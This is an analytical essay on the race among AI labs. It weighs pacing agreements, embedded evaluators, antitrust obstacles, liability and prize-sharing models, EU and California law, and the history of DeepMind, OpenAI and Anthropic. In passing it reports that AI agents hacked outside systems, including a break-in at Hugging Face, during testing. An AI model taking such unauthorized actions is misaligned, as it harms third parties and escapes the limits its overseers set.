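The September endorsements may have been sincere despite these plans. A company that will slow down only with its rivals has to keep raising money and releasing products until they agree. An insincere company would do the same, so outsiders can learn little about the companies' sincerity from their commercial behavior. They can learn more from the steps that Anthropic and OpenAI took to admit outside evaluators, because the companies gave up some privacy and control by taking them.

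Google, Meta and Musk's company committed to outside auditing through the accord, but the accord does not require employee-like access. In November Amodei was still proposing speed limits, now as part of an outline for legislation.

### Choosing something to measure

Without a measurable limit, each company can decide for itself that it is going slowly enough. The computing power used to train a model is an obvious thing to limit because companies can count it, but it is a poor guide to progress, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated the computing power used.

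*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. If companies froze training at 10²⁶ operations, a year later they could match a model that would take 6 × 10²⁶ operations with today's methods. If they would otherwise also have used four times as much computing power each year, their effective computing power would have grown 24-fold in that year, or about 4.6 doublings. With the freeze, it would still grow sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings, which is 56 percent of the former pace.

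Limiting all the computing power that companies use for research might work better. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to try out new algorithms. But companies use similar chips to serve customers, so someone would have to check which chips were being used for research.

Companies could also limit capabilities directly. Suppose labs agreed that the length of software tasks AI can complete should double every eight months instead of the present four, and that any measurement can be 20 percent too high or too low. After four months, a lab that kept the agreement would have AI that could complete tasks about 1.4 times as long. Measurement errors could make that appear to be 2.1 times, as if the lab had not slowed down. It would take more than nine months of measurements to reliably distinguish a lab that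 kept the agreement from one that ignored it. By then, a lab that ignored it would have gained nearly five months of progress on its rivals.

Tests of released models would also not cover the models that labs use only internally. A company can automate its research with those models, so the limit would have to apply to them too, but competitors cannot test them.

Even people with inside access can disagree about how fast a lab is moving. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. METR concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its own risk report in August. The two disagreed this much when no agreement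 to slow down depended on the answer, and they would probably disagree more if one did.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Amodei calls embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step for verifying any commitment about the pace of development. The evaluators would examine training methods as well as finished models, report incidents and check whether their company keeps its promises. The idea comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

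Anthropic and OpenAI have both started evaluation arrangements. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
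| Control over reports | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's agreement with the METR employees who helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face did not cover how the agents' behavior had arisen in training, which may have been the most important question.

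Embedded evaluators could learn things that tests of a finished model would miss. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator working inside the company might have heard about those warnings.

Competition limits how much of this knowledge can reach the public. Before METR published its November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This reason is plausible, because if AI has sped up Anthropic's research, an account of how would be valuable to every competitor, and releasing it could make the race worse.

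But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and readers of the redacted report have no way to check. Rivals can't check either, so they would have to rely on METR's word when deciding whether to hold back themselves.

Checks by an outside organization may be enough for companies to confirm that their rivals are keeping to a limit. Banks do not show their accounts to one another, but they can rely on examiners to notice when one is in trouble. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so with their permission it could tell each whether the other was keeping to a limit, without revealing either company's methods. The companies would then need to trust METR more than they trust each other, which is much easier. This arrangement would not cover Google, Meta or SpaceXAI unless they gave METR or a similar organization the same access.

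### Responding to a company that cheats

Evaluators would also reduce the reward for cheating. Suppose every lab has agreed to work at half its former speed and one secretly returns to full speed. It gains half a month of progress for every month the others fail to notice. If they have to rely on public tests, as in the earlier example, it could gain nearly five months, but if an evaluator reports it within a month, it gains two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh similarly conclude that a race is easier to stop when each firm learns quickly that the other has stopped.

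If one company breaks an agreement to slow down, the others could respond by abandoning it. That threat might deter cheating, but carrying it out would restart the race they all wanted to avoid. False alarms are also likely because progress is hard to measure, so the companies could restart the race when no one had cheated.

A milder response would be to let the other labs catch up. If the cheating lab gained two weeks and then slowed down again, its rivals could work at full speed for one month to restore their positions. The agreement would survive, and the lab would gain no lasting advantage from cheating. This works only if there is time to catch up. A lab that expects to reach AGI within weeks has little reason to worry about what its rivals will do next month. For the same reason, the threats in Abraham and colleagues' model become less effective as AGI approaches.

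Someone also has to decide whether a company has cheated. Felstead quotes Anthropic's requirement that a credible pause specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The White House Accord sets out none of these for the pace of development. It has board committees to make sure each company fixes its own problems, but a company that ignored its committee would face only criticism.

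### Why a working agreement could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", which means companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. A pause could look like an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

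Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit.

| Version of the scheme | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
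|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab has a separate contract with the same auditor | More defensible than a formal agreement, but one lab's failed test still restricts the others |
| The labs formally agree to pause | High, because a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |

Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties would help a pause hold because they give each company a reason to believe the others, but they also create legal danger because a court could use them as evidence that the companies made an agreement. OpenAI's charter, which says the company will stop competing with a rival and assist it in some circumstances, has the same problem. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the combination might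 amount to an agreement to restrict output.

Safety might not be an accepted defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that competitive bidding endangered the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the harms could be catastrophic and fall on people outside the market. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

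Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the executives' statements on September 12 were part of an unlawful agreement to slow down, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

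The public statements look like weak evidence of an agreement because they contain no limits, dates or obligations. Their vagueness makes them easier to defend in court but less useful for slowing development. The lawsuit may still discourage companies from making more specific statements.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. In a Senate hearing, Republican Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition.

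Most antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. Some thought courts could already distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion. Several wanted guidance from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, including quick answers to companies that submit a specific plan. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". The Chamber, a business lobby, did not publish a count of the answers, so the range of expert opinion is clearer than its exact balance.

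Antitrust guidance would help more with some kinds of cooperation than with others. One expert doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition at all after the *Professional Engineers* decision. Felstead points out that an existing law protects some joint research from being treated as automatically (per se) illegal, but not agreements to restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a public process with a time limit. A law that required companies to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies would not be conspiring by obeying it.

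Antitrust law therefore helps explain why the companies have not signed a binding agreement to limit their speed. It is a much weaker excuse for failing to share safety methods, give evaluators access or slow down individually. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. Felstead suggests that antitrust worries may have led them to test only models already on the market, but other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, would explain that too.

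### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. The leading labs could profit from a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe, because they could spend less on chips and research while customers kept paying for their existing models.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, had charged before the September essay that Amodei's warnings of doom would conveniently crush Anthropic's competition. Amodei's own argument gives critics some support, because he says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies could do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

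But a company would refuse to sign a voluntary agreement that made it lose its position, so a joint slowdown needs to give the leaders some protection against one another. The stronger objection concerns companies that are not yet leaders, and whether it holds depends on the details of the agreement.

Suppose a newcomer is six months behind the leading labs. If an agreement slows every company to half speed, the newcomer needs twelve months to reach the leaders' present level, so the slowdown doubles their lead in calendar time. If the agreement slows only the companies at the frontier, the newcomer catches up after twelve months. The newcomer would then have to join the agreement, or the others would have to abandon it.

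An agreement to slow down that binds every company equally protects the leaders. Exempting newcomers would make the leaders give up part of their lead, but it would also make the slowdown shorter and riskier, because a careless newcomer could catch up. Companies that want safety could therefore reasonably prefer an agreement without exemptions, which is also what a cartel would choose.

Other terms of an agreement would help distinguish a cartel from companies concerned with safety. A cartel would want to control prices and customers, and would prefer to supervise itself. Companies concerned with safety could leave prices alone, let outsiders set and check the limit, and publish what they agreed. They could also accept responsibility for the harm they cause. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that compliance with AI legislation should not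 protect companies from liability, whereas a company that wanted rules only to protect itself would have argued that it should.

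## Rules, liability and shared gains that would change the incentives

Companies that cannot agree to slow down may still slow down if the law reduces what each gains by hurrying. When a safety rule binds every developer, a careful company no longer loses customers to a careless one. Liability makes a developer pay for more of the harm it causes, and sharing the winner's gains reduces what a company loses by coming second. Governments could also change who competes by merging companies or starting a public project.

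### One rule for every developer

Gan compares a rule that binds every lab with restraint by only one. In the model, three labs race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Left to themselves, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If all three keep to the pace that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. If only one lab adopts that pace, its rivals cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 57 percent.

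To reduce the risk to 6 percent, the labs would have to spend almost nothing on capability research for years. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent. A politically realistic rule would therefore provide less than half of the possible benefit, even if Gan's illustrative numbers were right.

A rule's effect also depends on what it limits. Gan's requirement that labs devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety lowered the risk only to 54 percent, because the labs used the rest to go faster. With the same share of computing power devoted to safety and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

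### Making developers pay for the harm

In the earlier example of Tan's model, the prize is 10, deployment costs 4, and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each player would lose 90. Each player's payoff is 4 higher from deploying than from waiting, so both rush.

Suppose a player whose AGI causes a catastrophe must also pay a penalty of 20. The expected penalty is 4, which cancels the advantage of deploying first. Unlike the shared losses, the penalty falls only on the player that deploys.

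A more valuable prize requires a larger penalty. Tan finds that private liability of twice the loss to each player, or 180 in the example, eliminates the whole region of harmful racing. Players then deploy only for a prize above 50, which covers the expected harm to both of them. The factor of two comes from having two players. If a catastrophe would also harm the public, the liability would have to include the public's losses.

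Smaller penalties also help. In Tan's formula, every increase in liability raises the threshold for deployment, and Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms race in fewer situations if they bear any of society's losses.

Courts cannot collect more than a company owns, and after an extinction-level disaster there would be no courts and nobody to compensate. Tan accepts that no company or government could put up twice the cost of global ruin. Under the proposed solution, a developer would place money in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond in advance, and would forfeit it if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed.

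Tan argues that the threat of losing a deposit would deter developers from risking extinction as well as smaller disasters. Both could result from the same failure to make an AI share human goals, and a developer cannot tell beforehand how bad the consequences would be. A developer that avoids uncertified deployment to keep its deposit therefore also avoids some of the risk of extinction.

The deposit could be much smaller than Tan's formula suggests. Under the formula, a developer pays only if a catastrophe occurs, whereas a developer that skipped certification would certainly lose its deposit. In the example, a certain loss of 36 deters as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 180.

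The deposit gives developers a reason to pass the safety test required for a certificate, but the test may not detect the danger. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause partly because its own tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Tan also concedes that a developer might choose to forfeit the deposit if losing the race meant losing all control over its future. If the player that came second in the example lost another 10 by being dominated, the deposit needed to stop a race for a prize of 10 would rise from 4 to 12.

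### Giving the loser a share

A government could instead require the winner to share the prize. In Tan's model, the share needed to eliminate harmful racing rises toward one half as the possible catastrophe gets worse. At one half, both players would receive the same amount but only the first to deploy would pay for deployment, so neither would want to go first.

The two measures work better together. These values follow from Tan's formulas for the same example:

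| Liability for a catastrophe | Loser's share of the prize | Smallest prize worth racing for |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 |
| 90 | None | 27.5 |
| 180 | None | 50 |
| None | 25% | 10 |
| None | 45% | 50 |
| 80 | 25% | 50 |

Giving the loser a quarter of the gains cuts the liability needed from 180 to 80. Companies could not pay the full liability for a global disaster, so this is a strong reason to combine liability with shared gains.

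Tan cites the windfall clause, an existing proposal for sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes it as a promise by companies to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Such donations discourage racing less than giving the loser a share of the prize, which both lowers the winner's gain and raises the loser's. If the loser got nothing from the donations, the winner in the example would have to donate 90 percent of the prize to discourage racing as much as giving the loser 45 percent would.

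Rivals have little reason to trust a promise to share gains later, because a winner powerful enough to dominate them could refuse to pay. Companies could reduce this problem by exchanging shares before anyone wins, much as Tan's deposit collects a penalty before anyone deploys. This exchange might reassure investors, but it would do less to reassure a government that fears being conquered.

Labs could also share discoveries. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would keep some findings private, and foreign competitors would read the rest. Choi and colleagues also find that premature deployment becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more alike, which is another reason to doubt that sharing would help.

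*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would arrange for labs to pool computing power and data, and would charge them a fee equal to the extra danger from the resulting faster progress. According to the paper, this would eliminate Tan's region of harmful racing if pooling is worth much more to the labs than the fee and the scheme starts before progress becomes too rapid.

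Gan's model gives some idea of whether liability or sharing the prize would change labs' incentives more. In one version, the prize no longer depends on speed, as if the labs shared it completely. In another, each lab bears the full danger its research creates for the industry, as it would under perfect liability to its rivals.

| | Risk of catastrophe if the racing risk is 75% | Risk if the racing risk is 25% |
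|---|---|---|
| Speed no longer affects who gets the prize | 12% | About 10% |
| Each lab bears the full danger it creates | 33% | About 8% |
| One pace for every lab | 6% | 4% |

Sharing gains is much more effective than liability when the danger is high, but liability is slightly more effective when the danger is lower. Governments don't know which case they are in, which is another reason to use both.

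### Fewer firms, and when limits backfire

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine policies that change the firms or their resources. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed, so merging firms makes AGI safer.

In this model, limiting resources such as chips lowers the risk of doom when there are many firms but raises it when there are few, because those firms would have spent part of the lost resources on safety. Dziuda tells UChicago Harris that governments might do best to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A government that merged companies and also restricted their chips could undo some of the merger's benefit.

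In the model, a general limit on computing power backfires when there are few firms, but the effect reverses once there are so many that they would rather nobody built AGI. Executives' beliefs are therefore relevant evidence. If they sincerely expect AGI to be good for their companies despite the danger, the industry is below that cutoff, and the model predicts that the limit would backfire. A limit on capability research alone would be different, because companies could still use their remaining computing power for safety.

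The model also supports credible commitments. If one firm convinces its rivals that it will go slower and invest more in safety, they should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's analysis, however, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps. Otherwise they speed up. A commitment must also be hard to reverse, unlike Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company removed by rewriting its own policy.

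A government could start its own AGI project and require it to put safety before speed. According to UChicago Harris, this would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. But the project would have to stay cautious even when it fell behind. A government that feared losing to China might order the project to hurry, making it another competitor in the race.

### Safety against concentrated power

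In Gan's main scenario, mergers between labs would lower the risk of catastrophe from 81 percent with four labs to 75 percent with three and 53 percent with two. With a single lab, the risk would be 6 percent, because that lab would have the same incentives as an industry under the common rule. Most of the safety gain comes from the final merger, which would also be the most dangerous because it would leave one company in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

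If one company had a monopoly on frontier AI, no competitor could hire its worried employees or offer the public an alternative, and governments might come to depend on it. Safety would also depend much more on the character of the company's leaders, because competition would no longer rush them or prevent them from abusing their position. Even a careful monopolist would have little reason to consider losses that fall only on the public.

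A common rule would give labs the same incentive to slow down as a merger while keeping them as competitors, so it is preferable if a government can enforce it. But it gives more power to the regulator, which could favor one company or use AI for its own purposes. Court review, published reasons for decisions and limits on the regulator's authority would reduce that danger. Neither an American merger nor an American rule would remove Chinese competitors.

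### The law in Europe and California

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market and fine them up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could also "withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

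The EU AI Act's fines alone may be too small to slow a race. A fine of three percent of annual revenue equals about eleven days of revenue, which a company might accept to release a model months earlier. Losing the European market would cost far more. The Act covers every developer that sells there, including American and Chinese ones, so a company that takes the required precautions doesn't lose European customers to one that skips them.

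But the Act sets no limit on how fast AI may improve, and the Commission has few people to enforce it. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month.

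According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers dispute whether the Act covers agents that hacked other companies during testing. Some argue that the Act's research exemption applies. If they are right, the Act restrains what companies sell in Europe but has much less influence on the models they use internally to build the next generation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it may miss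 most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which used fewer.

Disclosure can help, since a company is more willing to take precautions when it can see its rivals taking them. But SB 53 doesn't make a company wait for safety research to catch up, and it does little to reduce the reward for being first.

### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation on frontier AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's reason for wanting a law, which is that a single company that ignored safety could endanger the public even if most of the others were careful. The principles affect the race in different ways:

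| Principle | Effect on the incentive to race |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training or internal use, and reports of serious incidents | Mainly disclosure |
| Mandatory testing, with government power to block releases and internal training | Removes the gain from skipping tests or building a model that fails them |
| Embedded evaluators in every frontier company | Disclosure, which also helps enforce the other rules |
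| A waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve future ones | Limits speed directly |
| Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Limits speed directly |

Under the last principle described in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the law would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without matching gains in safety and security. Parekh also cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

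Suppose a lab needs 180 days to build its next model with its existing AI, and its newest model would make the work 1.5 times as fast. The lab could finish in 120 days if it used the newest model immediately, or in 150 if it had to wait 90 days before using it. If the newest model made the work three times as fast, the same wait would lengthen the project from 60 days to 120. The rule therefore slows labs most when AI speeds up research most, which is the situation Amodei fears. Labs could evade the rule by improving their models in many small steps, unless the law counted the steps together.

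Anthropic has set itself a waiting period of only 14 days, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. The structural explanation predicts a short wait when a company waits alone, because waiting longer puts it at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must wait too. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments, which may also explain why the company started with a short period.

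Congress has not enacted any of these principles. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

### Regulatory capture

Critics suspect that leading AI companies support legislation because it would protect them from competitors. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts accusations of regulatory capture. According to Parekh, Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Most small companies would therefore avoid the cost of tests and audits, but a newcomer about to catch up with the leaders would not.

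Bueno de Mesquita gave UChicago Harris a less cynical explanation, which is that firms may want common rules because the rules relieve the pressure on all of them to sacrifice safety. A fishing captain who wanted a quota system so that nobody had to sail in a storm would be acting out of self-interest, but the system would still save lives. A company's motives for supporting a law therefore don't determine whether the law is good.

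The details of the law are better evidence. A company seeking protection would want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei instead wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and he would leave states free to go further in most areas. But his proposals for export controls and action against distillation would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not these measures made AI safer.

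Companies can also capture a regulator after a good law passes, particularly if only they understand the technology. Cohen told Stanton that society needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". The EU, which has 36 evaluators, and any future American agency may be able to challenge a lab's account of its own models only if they can hire enough experts, and AI companies compete for the same people with far more money.

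## Whether the race could have been avoided

Any law limiting the race today has to restrain companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. In 2014 only a few groups were trying to build AGI, and they had promised investors far less. A race might have been much easier to prevent then, although few people expected one.

The race was avoidable at a given date if someone could then have made a choice that would probably have prevented or greatly slowed it. Someone could have made that choice if they had the power and money to do so, even if they didn't see how much depended on it, so calling the race avoidable doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. A delay of a year or two would count as slowing the race greatly, since Amodei thinks that much extra time could greatly reduce the danger, but a delay of a few months would hardly count.

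People who think the race was unavoidable usually argue that if one group had held back, another would soon have taken its place. How soon depends on how many others were able to. Suppose each group, working alone, would start a race at some random time, after six years on average:

| Groups able to start a race | Average wait | Average wait if one holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 6 years |
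| 3 | 2 years | 3 years |
| 6 | 1 year | 1.2 years |

With these invented numbers, one of two groups can delay the race by three years by holding back, but one of six can delay it by only about ten weeks. The calculation assumes that the groups ignore each other. But a group that starts early can frighten others into starting too, so one group's decision may matter more than it does in the table.

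### DeepMind's sale to Google

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) reports that the founders thought their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. Hassabis told employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous.

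Larger companies made the race hard to avoid. In 2012 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students auctioned their services. DeepMind soon dropped out of the bidding, and Google won with an offer of $44 million. Hassabis decided that DeepMind had to sell because such rich companies were competing for researchers. Google offered $650 million and accepted two conditions: no military use of DeepMind's technology, and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions.

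Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, tried to stop the sale because he distrusted Google's co-founder Larry Page. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he told Hassabis, according to a biography of Musk quoted in Fortune (2023). Business Insider reports that Musk and the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves, but their attempt never reached the company's board.

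Hassabis could have looked for more patient investors or tried to sell DeepMind to Musk. Either choice would probably have changed who took part in the race without preventing it. Google already employed Hinton and could afford to hire many others, and Facebook and Baidu were also looking for talent.

A better opportunity may have come after the sale. The oversight board first met on August 14, 2015, at SpaceX, with Musk and Page present. According to Metz and colleagues, the two men had quarreled a few weeks earlier over whether AI would destroy humanity. If the board had convinced Musk that outsiders could restrain Google, he would have had less reason to help start a competitor that December. But Google would have had to give outsiders real power over a company it had just bought, so the chance was probably small.

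In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces, Hassabis said that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime researchers could have used the same ideas in specialized systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

Ten years would easily count as greatly slowing the race. But Hassabis needed the magic wand because nobody was in a position to make that choice. He could have campaigned for the facility, but governments would have had to pay for it when most people thought AGI was remote, and Google and Facebook would have had to stop hiring the same scientists.

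### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

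Altman reasoned that someone would build AGI anyway, so it might as well be a group he trusted. Every group that acts on this reasoning gives the next group more reason to believe that someone will build AGI anyway, which helps make that prediction true.

Altman and Musk had options other than starting a lab. They were also planning a public letter about regulation, and in June Altman suggested waiting to release it until the new lab was under way. They could have published the letter first and backed it with their money and reputations. They could also have paid for safety research that any developer could use. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding for the lab, and that much money would have paid for a great deal of safety research or advocacy for regulation.

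OpenAI's founders planned precautions. In emails that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. Another founder, Greg Brockman, hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind began before the public had heard of OpenAI. On the morning OpenAI was announced in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers, and suggested raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", in a message listed by Internal Tech Emails, which publishes documents from the case.

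The need for computing power then made the competition much more expensive. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, estimated that a competitive lab needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times as large as before. In July he wrote that OpenAI should have the best AI results every year and expand from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. That month Musk sent his co-founders an article about China's AI plans, calling it perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a plan to add a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually turn the work into a government project, though he marked the date for this with question marks.

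By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who worked for Musk at Tesla, warned that a lab that published its research but couldn't seriously compete might make things worse, because Google could copy its advances and use them on a larger scale. Brockman wanted OpenAI to expand, but wrote that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

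Within two years, people who had set out to build a calmer alternative to Google were planning a for-profit company, largely to keep up with it. The structural claim predicts this kind of change, but the emails also record a struggle over control. Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk wanted absolute power over AGI, and they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to Altman. Competition explains why they needed money, but it explains this dispute less well.

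Others might have taken OpenAI's place if its founders had held back, because the underlying technology would probably have arrived anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. That same year, researchers at Baidu published evidence for OpenAI's main bet, that larger models trained on more data would keep improving.

The public race might have started later without OpenAI. Google kept its chatbot from the general public until after ChatGPT appeared, and might otherwise have stayed cautious for a year or more. Anthropic would probably not have existed, since its founders left OpenAI to start it.

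### Worried founders and new competitors

Fear of a dangerous rival led people to found one new competitor after another. According to the Barrington Hills Observer (2023), each split among the worried founders added to the competition and made the companies advance AI faster.

| New lab | Founded | Whom its founders distrusted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google and DeepMind |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI's leaders |
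| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI and Google |

Each founder may have been right that a rival was less careful and still have increased the danger by starting a new lab. Suppose a founder thinks that a rival's AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a more careful lab's would have a 15 percent chance. If a new lab has an even chance of winning, founding it seems to lower the risk to 22.5 percent. But if the extra competition makes both labs hurry and adds 10 percentage points to each lab's risk, the overall risk is 32.5 percent. The new lab would then need more than a two-thirds chance of winning to make the world safer. These numbers are invented, but a founder who compares only how careful the two labs are would overlook this effect of competition.

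Anthropic's founders had seen this happen to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models, thought its 2019 deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, and left when that failed. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year, and that seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them.

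Anthropic's founders could have studied safety without building frontier models. Paul Christiano, who also left OpenAI in 2021, did so by starting the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. Amodei argued that learning what the dangers are requires building and studying powerful systems. In his second essay on pacing, he adds that he also hoped to start a race to the top.

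If Amodei and his colleagues had made Christiano's choice, OpenAI would still have had Microsoft's money and GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Google would still have had more researchers and computers than OpenAI. So the two companies would probably have raced without Anthropic, though the race might have been less intense.

### The release of ChatGPT

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives told their staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. Kevin Roose described the decision in a *New York Times* column, which Picciano (2023) reposted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*. OpenAI had been planning to release GPT-4, a much better model, early in 2023. But some executives worried that rivals would release chatbots first, and they thought releasing an older model could bring in useful feedback. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after staff were told to release a chatbot.

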